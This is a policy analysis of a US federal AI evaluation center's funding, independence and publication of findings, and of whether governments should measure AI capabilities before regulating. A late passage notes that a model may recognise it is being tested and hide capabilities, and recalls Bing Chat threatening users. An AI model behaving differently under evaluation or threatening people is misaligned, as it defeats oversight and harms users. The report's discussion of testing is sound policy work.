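| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Trahan and Obernolte | None reported | Reporting of safety incidents; a revised version would add audits | Trahan is revising it |

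H.R. 9363 is the narrowest of the three. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a June draft of the bill, would add the Center to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Center would evaluate risks to national and economic security and work with companies that volunteer, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The Center would do much the same work as now, but a Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish it without a new law.

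The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. At the meeting, Obernolte called the $20 million a year in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a larger sum but wanted one that would not "undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte then withdrew the amendment.

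Roll Call and FedScoop report that Obernolte withdrew the proposed increase, and Roll Call quotes him as saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. According to another account of the meeting, a spending ceiling blocked it. Babin's remark suggests that cost was a concern, but the committee did not vote the amendment down, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said she would have supported it.

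The $20 million a year that H.R. 9363 would authorize is less than the $27 million the President requested for the bill's first year. Congress can appropriate more than it has authorized, but House rules let a member object to a spending bill that does so, unless the House waives the rule. Passing H.R. 9363 unchanged could therefore make the President's request slightly harder to fund. The amount also stays the same for six years, so with inflation of 3% a year, it would buy in 2032 only what $17 million buys in 2027.

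At IFP's average cost of about $450,000 per employee, $20 million would pay for around 44 people and $100 million for around 220. IFP estimated that a limited version of the Center would cost $26 million and a fully equipped one $84 million, so $20 million would be too little for either, while $100 million would be enough for the full version. The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the Center may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it too. If the cap stays, the Center might have money for more specialists than it is allowed to hire.

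The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a broader package that also includes the $100 million figure. It combines a section on the Center with rules for frontier models. According to Roll Call, the draft would also override many state AI laws, provide for monitoring of AI's effects on workers, and make permanent a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power.

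*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that Obernolte's summer bill would give the Center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The article does not name the bill, and its description could fit either the June draft or the later FRONTIER Act by the same two members. Obernolte told reporters that lawmakers had made considerable progress, and House Republicans hope to pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January.

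That looks difficult, because the two members of Congress who wrote the FRONTIER Act may no longer agree on it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override state laws only where they are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand reporting of safety incidents, and require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Companies would therefore have to disclose information that a forecasting unit now gets only if they cooperate.

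Members who support a larger Center may still vote against the package because of its effect on state laws. H.R. 9363 avoids that dispute, which probably helped it win a unanimous vote. The Center would benefit most if Congress passed H.R. 9363 separately, with a higher sum. Supporters of the package might object that the Center is one of its most popular parts, and that dealing with it separately would leave members less reason to compromise on the rest. But the Center has already gone years without a settled legal basis, and the argument over state laws could easily last several more.

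The EPIC Act would instead raise private money through a new non-profit foundation that supports NIST's work. The foundation could pay for things that are awkward to fund from a government budget, such as prizes for new tests or fellowships for visiting researchers. It could also pay for timing experts as they complete long tasks.

Private money is less suitable for the Center than for most of NIST, because the companies with the most to give are often the ones it tests. If OpenAI paid for a hacking test and its model was rated safe, outsiders would have reason to doubt the result. The foundation could refuse donations for this work from AI developers and their large investors, but that would leave it with fewer potential donors.

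### Money that needs no new law

Commerce could give the Center more money without waiting for Congress to pass any of these bills, most simply by moving it within NIST. An extra $17 million is only 2% of what the research account received for 2026 outside earmarks. But the 2026 law requires the appropriations committees to approve such changes in advance, and because it gives the Center "up to" $10 million, they would have to agree to exceed that limit. These conditions would normally stay in force under a stopgap. The move would also take money from other NIST laboratories in a year when the President already wants to cut them.

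Commerce also has a Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which collects money left over in the department's expired accounts and uses it for one-off projects such as computer systems and buildings. It could suit the expensive parts of an evaluation unit that IFP's estimates leave out, such as secure rooms for classified tests or a protected cluster for model weights. It would be a poor way to pay salaries, because permanent jobs need steady funding and the amount left over changes from year to year.

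A third option is for other agencies to pay the Center for particular tests. The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy services from another. For example, the Treasury could pay the Center to test whether a new model can break into a simulated bank. An agency that has paid for a result also has more reason to use it, which would partly address Whittlestone and Clark's worry about measurement that no decision-maker uses.

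BIS would be an obvious customer, since it leaves the assessment of models to the Center. Spending $10 million on these assessments would take 2.4% of BIS's budget in the Senate draft, and it would match the Center's appropriation and so double its funding. Developers might be less open with the Center if half its money came from an enforcement agency. BIS could reduce this risk by paying only for tests of foreign and open-weight models.

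Payments like these can supplement an appropriation but should not replace it. A customer can cancel after a year, but hiring and clearing a specialist and building a good test takes longer. Customers also tend to pay for answers to questions they already have, so an agency in 2025 would probably not have ordered a test for a danger it had not yet thought of.

### What the stopgap costs the Center

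The current stopgap funding law, which President Trump signed on 2 September, lasts until 11 December (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). By 30 November, none of the 12 annual spending bills for 2027 had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, said he was "not hearing anybody talking about" finishing the bills in December (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

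Party leaders disagree about how long the next stopgap should last. According to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, the White House has suggested 31 March, while Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, prefers February. She also wants to pass the less controversial full-year bills now. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that Patty Murray, DeLauro's counterpart in the Senate, wants to extend all funding into early 2027 so that the new Democratic majority has more influence.

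The table shows roughly how much the Center could spend by each date if it stayed at $10 million a year, and how much it could spend at the rate the President requested.

| Stopgap lasts until | At $10 million a year | At $27 million a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December | $2.0 million | $5.3 million | $3.4 million |
| 28 February | $4.1 million | $11.2 million | $7.0 million |
| 31 March | $5.0 million | $13.5 million | $8.5 million |
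| 30 September (the whole year) | $10.0 million | $27.0 million | $17.0 million |

The Center may even have less to spend in 2027 than the roughly $15 million it had in 2026, because the two-year loan has run out. At the stopgap rate, it would have $10 million plus any part of the loan that NIST had not yet spent.

If Congress provided the full $27 million on 1 April, the Center would have spent about $5 million in the first half of the year and have $22 million left for the second. To use it all, it would have to spend more than four times as fast. It could carry money over if the final law kept the House bill's terms, but it could not recover the lost time. Recruiting outside experts usually takes three to six months, so those recruited in April would arrive between July and October, or later for classified work.

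Congress can add exceptions, which officials call anomalies, to a stopgap for programmes that need more money or new powers. The White House sent Congress a list of requested anomalies in late November. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes requests for NASA's Moon programme, submarines, military health care and the Golden Dome missile defence system, but mentions none for the Center. The $5 billion requested for Golden Dome is about 300 times the increase the Center would need. If the full list omits the Center too, the administration evidently thinks its own request for the Center can wait until spring.

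Adding the Center to the next stopgap would be the quickest solution. It would cost little and have support in both parties, and the President has already requested the money. The main objection is that every exception encourages members to demand others, and negotiators are already struggling to avoid a shutdown. Some Democrats refuse to back a stopgap that does not restrict funding for the war in Iran. If funding lapsed on 12 December, developers could keep releasing models, but the Center would probably have to suspend much of its testing.

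### The Congress that convenes in January

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, according to Lau and colleagues. From 3 January, Murray is set to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, and DeLauro is in line to lead the House one. This could help the Center, because DeLauro has called 11 of the 12 House committee bills "deeply flawed" and wants more money for Democratic priorities (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). Democrats will also take control of the Science Committee, and Lofgren, a Democrat, has already backed the $100 million amendment.

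Most spending bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the new Democratic majority will need at least four Republican votes there, as well as the President's signature. That should not be an obstacle to the $27 million for the Center, which the President requested. A tenfold increase to $100 million is much less likely for 2027, partly because the Center could not hire enough people to use the money in the months remaining after a spring agreement. A more realistic plan would be $27 million for 2027, followed by larger increases in 2028 and 2029 as its staff grows.

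Bills that have not become law by 3 January, including H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors may find more interest than before. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. More than two dozen members have joined and plan to help write AI bills.

DeLauro and Murray also want to limit the administration's ability to withhold money that Congress has approved. Akin expects them to seek restrictions on "pocket rescissions", in which a President asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the year that they expire before Congress can refuse. NIST's research money would be less exposed to this tactic under the House bill, because that money would not expire. But the administration could still spend less than the full amount on the Center if the new explanatory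 statement kept the words "up to".

Congress might also fail to agree on a full-year bill and instead extend the stopgap through September, as it did for fiscal year 2025. The Center would then receive about $10 million for the fourth year in a row.

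## Would the findings be independent, published and acted on?

As of early December 2026, nothing guarantees that the Center's findings will be independent, published or acted on. The Center exists by decision of the Commerce Secretary rather than by statute, so its director has no fixed term, its staff have no legal duty to publish, and no agency has to respond to its results. During 2026 the White House reportedly removed one director, stopped the Center's public assessments and began to manage it more directly. A larger budget would pay for better tests but would not change who controls the results.

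### Two directors in four months

In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the Center, then removed him after four days. News organisations agree that he lost the job within days, but the reason is less certain. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from June, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and its unnamed sources say some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Burns had to leave the Center altogether. Mitchell (2026) first wrote in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns would, then withdrew the statement in a correction.

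A reasonable objection to appointing him was that he would have supervised tests of models from both Anthropic, his former employer, and its competitors, and a rival with a bad result could have questioned his fairness. But the administration could have addressed this before hiring him, for example by having a deputy handle the Anthropic tests.

Chris Fall took over the Center and in May announced its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. He called independent measurement science "essential to understanding frontier AI", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer reported that the announcement later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. The Wall Street Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order. The Center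 continued testing models after the announcement was removed.

Fall confirmed his resignation on 20 July, after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not named one by November, when the head of NIST was also the Center's acting director.

### What the June order did

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to jointly create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework through which developers give the government early access.

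| Agency | Separate role under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Sets up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes |
| NSA | Its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" |
| CISA | Directs the defence of civilian agencies' systems, and helps agencies, states, hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate |
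| NIST | None; the three lead agencies must consult it about the measuring process and the framework |

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

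An earlier draft gave Commerce an even smaller part. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations and allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

Giving the NSA a leading role makes sense for testing hacking ability. Its staff know how foreign governments break into networks, and they can use secret attack methods in their tests. But the process does not cover biological or chemical weapons, which the Center also evaluates. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the order provides no new money, relying instead on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse.

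The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order had created a new group to do what the Center was already doing. A presidential memorandum on national security, issued the same week, also mentioned security officials but not the Center in its section on AI threats. But the order did not abolish the Center or end its agreements, and Reuters reported in October that the Center had a role in the testing framework.

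### The halt in publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the Center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The order does not require such a halt. It makes the new hacking benchmark classified, but directs the three agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

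Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that other researchers build on the Center's published findings, and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's involvement and asked only that the Center be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". He relied on the Journal's article, so his letter does not independently confirm the halt.

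The Associated Press's November report that the Center had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The Center and UK AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July. The Center also released guidance on AI incidents in October and a draft on measuring uplift in November. Its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, came out in October, although Scale AI published it.

The Center seems to have stopped publishing results for individual American models. Its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gave separate scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, but the July assessment gave only an average for the leading American models, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* shows. They averaged 76.2% on a test of exploiting browser flaws, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. A bank could learn from this that the leading American models were better at hacking than Kimi K3,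 but not which of them was the most dangerous.

The original reason for the halt has also weakened, since CBS News reported that the White House finished the voluntary framework in August. If officials stopped publication only until the framework was ready, the Center should have been able to resume in the autumn.

A record limited to Chinese models would be misleading even if it were accurate, because a company choosing between a Chinese and an American model would see government evidence of only one model's weaknesses. Readers would also have reason to wonder whether officials were publishing the results that suited their policy. Kimi K3 had just revived a debate within the administration about restricting Chinese models, and an assessment of the model was useful to both sides. That does not show that politics influenced the assessment, and UK AISI's participation is some evidence that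 it did not.

### Closer to the White House

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The force reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of its four leaders comes from Commerce, and the announcement described no role for the Center.

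Eight days later The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters summarised the report but could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce. An unnamed Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the Center six months earlier. If so, the White House had a part in running the Center from about the time it removed Burns.

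The Associated Press published a similar but not identical account on 8 November, in which two unnamed former officials said that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the Center and instead described the work of the Super Intelligence Force. It is therefore unclear whether the three officials have moved, and how their findings would reach the Force, since neither Kratsios nor Cairncross is among its leaders.

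An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal one. If an order put the Center under Kratsios, a congressional committee could ask him why it had not published a report. When staff formally answer to NIST but take instructions from the White House, officials at each can say the other made the decision.

### Independence and influence

A finding is independent of developers if the company that made the model cannot soften or suppress it, and independent of the White House if the President's staff cannot. It has influence if it changes what officials do. Independence and influence can conflict, because the people best placed to act on a finding often have a political reason to change it.

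Suppose the Center finds, a week before an American model's release, that the model can break into the control systems of power stations. If the testers work for the White House, a senior official could call the developer's chief executive that afternoon. But that official may have spent months promising that the administration would not slow the industry down, and could ask the testers to call the result preliminary. Testers in an independent body could refuse, but officials might not read their report until after the release.

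The June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed how little influence the Center had from outside the White House. According to Transformer, the Center appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the outcome seems to have depended mostly on a struggle between presidential advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders. Someone from the Center in the White House might have been able to tell them whether Anthropic's safeguards were worse than its rivals'.

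Moving the Center closer to the White House could therefore improve decisions, and the Associated Press reports that some people also expect the move to bring it more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials would alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. On this view, the Center could also lose its independence from developers, whose executives can call the President's staff more easily than they can influence a laboratory at NIST. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly describes the administration as susceptible to outside interests.

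Not all developers want a weaker Center. OpenAI has lobbied to preserve the Center's powers and increase its resources. The Journal's analysts thought companies might worry that security officials would call their models risky and delay them, so companies may prefer a scientific agency to the NSA. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence that the Center is strict, but it suggests that the company trusts the Center.

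Britain's UK AISI has influence in government and also publishes its findings. It has no direct regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. It publishes results for named American models, including the two that broke into its hardest range in December. This is somewhat easier for Britain, because a British minister has less reason to protect OpenAI than an American one does. But the British example suggests that an adviser can take findings to the head of government without the leader's staff deciding which ones are published.

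### What to publish, and when

Published results are useful to people who cannot test models themselves. A hospital choosing a model can compare how easily attackers get around each one's safeguards, and a state legislator can check whether a proposed law addresses an ability that models actually have. Publication also lets researchers find mistakes in the tests. It makes findings harder to ignore, because officials who do nothing about a public warning have to explain why if it comes true.

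The case for secrecy is strongest for details that someone could exploit. A transcript of a model breaking into a network is also a set of instructions for doing so. Developers may share less if a report could reveal an unreleased product, and they could train their models on published test questions. A score alone is much less dangerous. A criminal could use it to choose a model, but in most cases could learn the same thing by trying a few.

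The reasons for secrecy also expire at different times, so a report does not have to be entirely public or entirely secret.

| Part of a finding | Reason to withhold it | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, number of attempts, budget and uncertainty | May reveal an unreleased model | On the day of release |
| The threats that testers considered | Little | On the day of release |
| A way around the model's safeguards | Attackers can use it | After the developer has fixed it |
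| New flaws in other companies' software | Attackers can use them | After a fix is widely installed |
| Test questions | Developers could train on them | When the test is retired, if the content is safe |
| Steps for making a weapon | Permanently dangerous | Never |

Open-weight models are a difficult case because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. The Kimi K3 assessment shows a reasonable way to handle them, giving defenders a useful warning without giving attackers a method. The testers disclosed that the model's safeguards had not blocked its attacks and that it had finished a simulated network attack once in ten attempts.

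A report with sensitive evidence usually has a public summary and a restricted annex containing that evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) used this format for a joint report of 20 November on Chinese AI models. The public part contains the findings and recommendations, including a warning that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave. A classified annex follows for readers with clearances.

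Under this approach, most readers cannot check the summary against the annex, so an official who wanted to hide a bad result could approve a bland summary and classify everything else. To make this harder, the testers should write and sign the summary, and the annex should go to the congressional committees that oversee the Center. The Center should also list every evaluation it completes, even when it cannot yet release the result. It has published only a few so far, and without a list outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished ones have anything in common.

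Fixed deadlines would also help. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces in advance when it will publish unemployment figures, so people would notice if it withheld a bad month's figures. The Center could likewise commit to publishing a summary within 30 days of a model's release, or publicly stating which reason for secrecy applies.

### Other homes for the unit

H.R. 9363 would order a study of moving the Center out of NIST. The table compares the main options as their supporters describe them. "Insulation" means protection from pressure by politicians and developers.

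| Home | Access to models | Pay | Authority | Insulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center inside NIST | Voluntary | Civil service limits | None over developers | Weak against politicians, better against developers |
| Separate Commerce office | Voluntary, unless Congress requires it | Civil service limits, unless Congress lifts them | Could license private auditors | Probably weaker, because it would be closer to the Secretary |
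| Energy Department | Voluntary, with strong classified facilities | More flexible at contractor-run laboratories | None over AI developers | Weak at headquarters, somewhat better at the laboratories |
| Federally funded laboratory | Depends on Commerce's agreements | Can compete with industry if Congress pays for it | None | Moderate, because Commerce controls the contract |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | From companies that opt in | Auditors set their own | Accredits auditors and assigns them | Good against developers, uncertain against politicians |
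| Licensed private auditors | A company would have to hire one | Auditors set their own | None over a model's release | Good against politicians, weak against the company that pays |

**A separate Commerce office** would give the unit a higher rank. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would create one outside NIST and have it license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier models. The office could withdraw a careless auditor's licence, which NIST cannot do. But it would do little to protect findings from politics, because it would still answer to the Commerce Secretary, whose department exists mainly to promote economic growth.

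**The Energy Department** has national-security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. It would be the strongest choice if most of the work were nuclear or other classified tests. But developers might find it harder to work openly with a weapons laboratory, and other agencies, hospitals and banks could not use results they were not cleared to read. Some lawmakers have also considered the State Department and the Pentagon, but each would probably favour the part of the work closest to its own mission.

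**A federally funded laboratory** mainly solves the problem of pay. The Federation of American Scientists, which proposes a National AI Laboratory under the Commerce Department, writes that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government salaries, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. The 2026 cap is $197,200, so that means about $394,000 for new PhDs and at least $986,000 for senior researchers. A laboratory of this kind would be allowed to pay such salaries, but Congress would have to provide the money. The Federation's example, the Software Engineering Institute, has roughly 700 staff and about $130 million a year, which is only about $186,000 per person for all expenses, including equipment.

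The laboratory could also attract researchers who want to publish, since many in industry cannot. The Federation recommends that the sponsoring agency set the objectives and let the laboratory choose its projects. Sponsors do not always allow this much freedom. People complained of micromanagement after the Energy Department tightened oversight of its own laboratories. A White House that can stop the Center from publishing could also ask Commerce to put the same restriction in the laboratory's contract.

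Such laboratories have recently taken about 18 months to set up. If Commerce began in January 2027, the National AI Laboratory would open around July 2028. Commerce would need the Center until then, and afterwards to judge the laboratory's work, so the laboratory is better seen as an addition to the Center than a replacement.

**An evaluation clearinghouse** would address the problem of AI companies choosing their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, fund them through fees from companies that opt in, and assign them to those companies. Its job would differ from those of the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws and the reporting office that the Federation once proposed for BIS.

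Neutral assignment matters because auditors vary in how thorough they are. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, independently of the others. If a company can approach three auditors and use the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses the danger is

1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

If the clearinghouse assigns one auditor and the company has to accept the result, the chance stays at 30%. The scheme's main weakness is that it is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad report can stay out.

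**Licensed private auditors** could examine companies without waiting for a government unit to hire. Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, a frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. This would still improve on the voluntary system, in which companies can limit an evaluator's access or drop the evaluator. Private auditors would be hard for the White House to silence, but they would depend on developers for income, and most could not run tests that use classified information.

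None of these options protects the unit much from a determined President. Every executive department answers to him, and the Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies as well. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned his power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. A law giving the Center's director a fixed term might therefore offer less security than its supporters hope. A duty to publish would be more robust, because Congress and the public could see when the Center had missed a deadline, whoever was in charge.

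Congress could increase the Center's influence in a similar way, by requiring agencies to answer its findings. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and cannot order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply to its recommendations in writing within 90 days. For AI the deadline would have to be much shorter, perhaps ten days for an urgent finding, and some replies would have to stay classified. The agency could still decide to do nothing, but an official would have to sign a statement of the reason.

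## Should governments measure AI capabilities before they regulate them?

Governments should measure what AI models can do before deciding which ones to restrict, but they can require developers to supply evidence before those measurements exist. A ban on releasing a model can do great damage if officials have misjudged the model, whereas an unnecessary report takes up some of a company's staff time. Measuring capabilities has little value unless someone can act on the results.

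The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

### The case for measuring first

A rule has to define which models it covers, and lawmakers without capability measurements have to use a substitute, usually the number of operations used to train a model. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal and the Senate's S. 5616 both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. UK AISI's experiments with larger token budgets showed how much this can matter. A 10²⁶ threshold could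 therefore cover a harmless large model and exempt a smaller one that becomes dangerous when given a large token budget.

IFP's example is that lawmakers cannot tell without tests how capable an open-weight model must be before it poses an unacceptable biological risk. If they set the limit too low, they will block useful research, and if they set it too high, a developer may publish weights that nobody can withdraw.

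Independent measurement also provides a check on developers' claims about their own models. A developer has reason to exaggerate a model's abilities to investors and customers, and to play them down when a high score might bring restrictions. DeepSeek's own figures made V4 Pro look much closer to the American frontier than the Center's did. Lawmakers and banks can judge such claims more accurately if an organization with no commercial interest publishes an estimate. Developers may also make more careful claims if they expect an official result to contradict them within weeks. The Center can provide this check only if it publishes its results, including those for American models.

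The ability to measure AI capabilities is also useful whatever policy a government later adopts. *Radical Optionality*, a project by Winter and Bullock, recommends building the capacity to test models before release, whether the tests end up voluntary or compulsory. A licensing authority would need such tests to decide on licences, and a government that left the market alone would still need them to warn hospitals and banks. *Radical Optionality* also argues that officials shouldn't assume they will notice a fast trend in time. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that solar power's growth would level off or fall, but the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year, a ninefold increase in ten years.

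This is a strong argument for paying for the Center. It does not show that every rule should wait until the Center is ready.

### What a test is worth

This example uses invented numbers to show when testing is worthwhile. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, putting it on general sale would cause 100 units of harm. Restricting it would forfeit 15 units of benefit, whether or not it is dangerous. Without a test, officials should allow the model, because the expected harm is 10 units (10% of 100), less than the 15 units lost by restricting it.

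Now suppose a test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones. If officials restrict every model that the test flags, the expected cost is

15 × (0.1s + 0.9f) + 100 × 0.1 × (1 − s).

The first part is the cost of restricting flagged models, and the second is the harm from dangerous models the test misses. In the table, each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models.

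| What officials do | Cost of restrictions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every model without testing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Restrict every model without testing | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Act on a test that catches 80% of dangerous models | 2.55 | 2.00 | 4.55 |
| Act on a test that catches 40% | 1.95 | 6.00 | 7.95 |
| Run either test, but have no power to act on it | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The better test cuts losses by more than half, even though 53% of the models it flags are safe. Restricting flagged models would still be the better choice because missing a dangerous model causes nearly seven times the loss of restricting a safe one, though officials would have trouble justifying this to a company whose model is safe. If a test catches less than about 16% of dangerous models, so many of its warnings are false alarms that officials would do better to ignore them.

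The last row is close to the position of the Center, which nobody has a legal duty to heed, according to Transformer. A more accurate test saves nothing if nobody acts differently because of the result. Acting on it need not mean restricting a model, since CISA could also warn electricity companies.

A test is also less valuable when its result comes late. Suppose the harm and the cost of restrictions both build up evenly over the year after a model is ready. Officials can allow release during the 80% test or hold the model back until the test is finished. If the developer publishes the weights before the result arrives, a restriction comes too late to help.

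| Time the test takes | Release the model during the test | Hold it back during the test | Publish the weights during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.00 | 5.42 | 10 |
| 3 months | 5.91 | 7.16 | 10 |
| 6 months | 7.28 | 9.78 | 10 |
| 12 months | 10.00 | 15.00 | 10 |

With these numbers, releasing a model that the developer can withdraw and testing it quickly is slightly better than holding it back. An open-weight model is worth holding back for as long as six months. Holding back would also be better for a closed model that could do most of its harm in the first week, a realistic worry with hacking.

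The example also suggests that a government should use a weaker test rather than wait for an excellent one. Using the 40% test saves 2.05 per model compared with having no test. If ten models came out while the Center was building the better test, using the 40% test on them would save about 20.

### Objections from people who want rules sooner

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating makes that evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of this evidence and have little reason to release what counts against them. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Evidence about rare disasters also tends to arrive too late. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth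 launch, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings.

The paper also compares calls for more evidence on AI with those once made by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. That history shows that companies can use such calls to delay regulation, but other people may make them sincerely. Casper and colleagues quote politicians including Zoe Lofgren, who opposed a California AI bill in 2024, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In 2026 she supported a much larger budget for the Center, which would help produce the evidence she had found lacking.

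Casper and colleagues distinguish between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label sooner. This seems right, and it removes much of the conflict between measuring first and regulating now. The paper mainly criticizes an article by seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy and also wanted a registry of models, evaluations and incident reports.

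Another objection is that voluntary testing produces partial evidence. Third Way, a Washington think tank, notes that companies can "walk away at any time" and proposes requiring models to pass tests before release. Companies would be most likely to refuse the tests that matter most. In the example above, if the developers of half the dangerous models refused, the 80% test would catch only 40% of all dangerous models, and the expected cost would rise from 4.55 to 7.95.

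The government could fix this by requiring access without taking the power to block a release. OpenAI proposed something similar in June 2026. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would make testing before release compulsory, but the government could not block the model, and the developer could release it once a deadline had passed. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a test that cannot block its releases. Still, the plan would be an improvement because developers could not refuse testing, provided that the Center had enough staff to finish before the deadline.

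The hardest objection to answer is that a passed test may give false reassurance. Testers may fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, the model may recognise that it is being tested, and benchmarks can miss failures that appear in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

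In the example, a model that passes the 40% test still has a 6.9% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before the test. That is a small improvement, but officials or customers might drop other precautions because the model passed. If that raised the harm from each missed model from 100 to more than about 134, the 40% test would be worse than no test. For the 80% test, the harm would have to reach about 370. Testers should therefore report the risk that remains after a pass and list what they did not try. A government seal of approval would be a mistake, at least while the tests are this unreliable.

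### Objections from people wary of regulation

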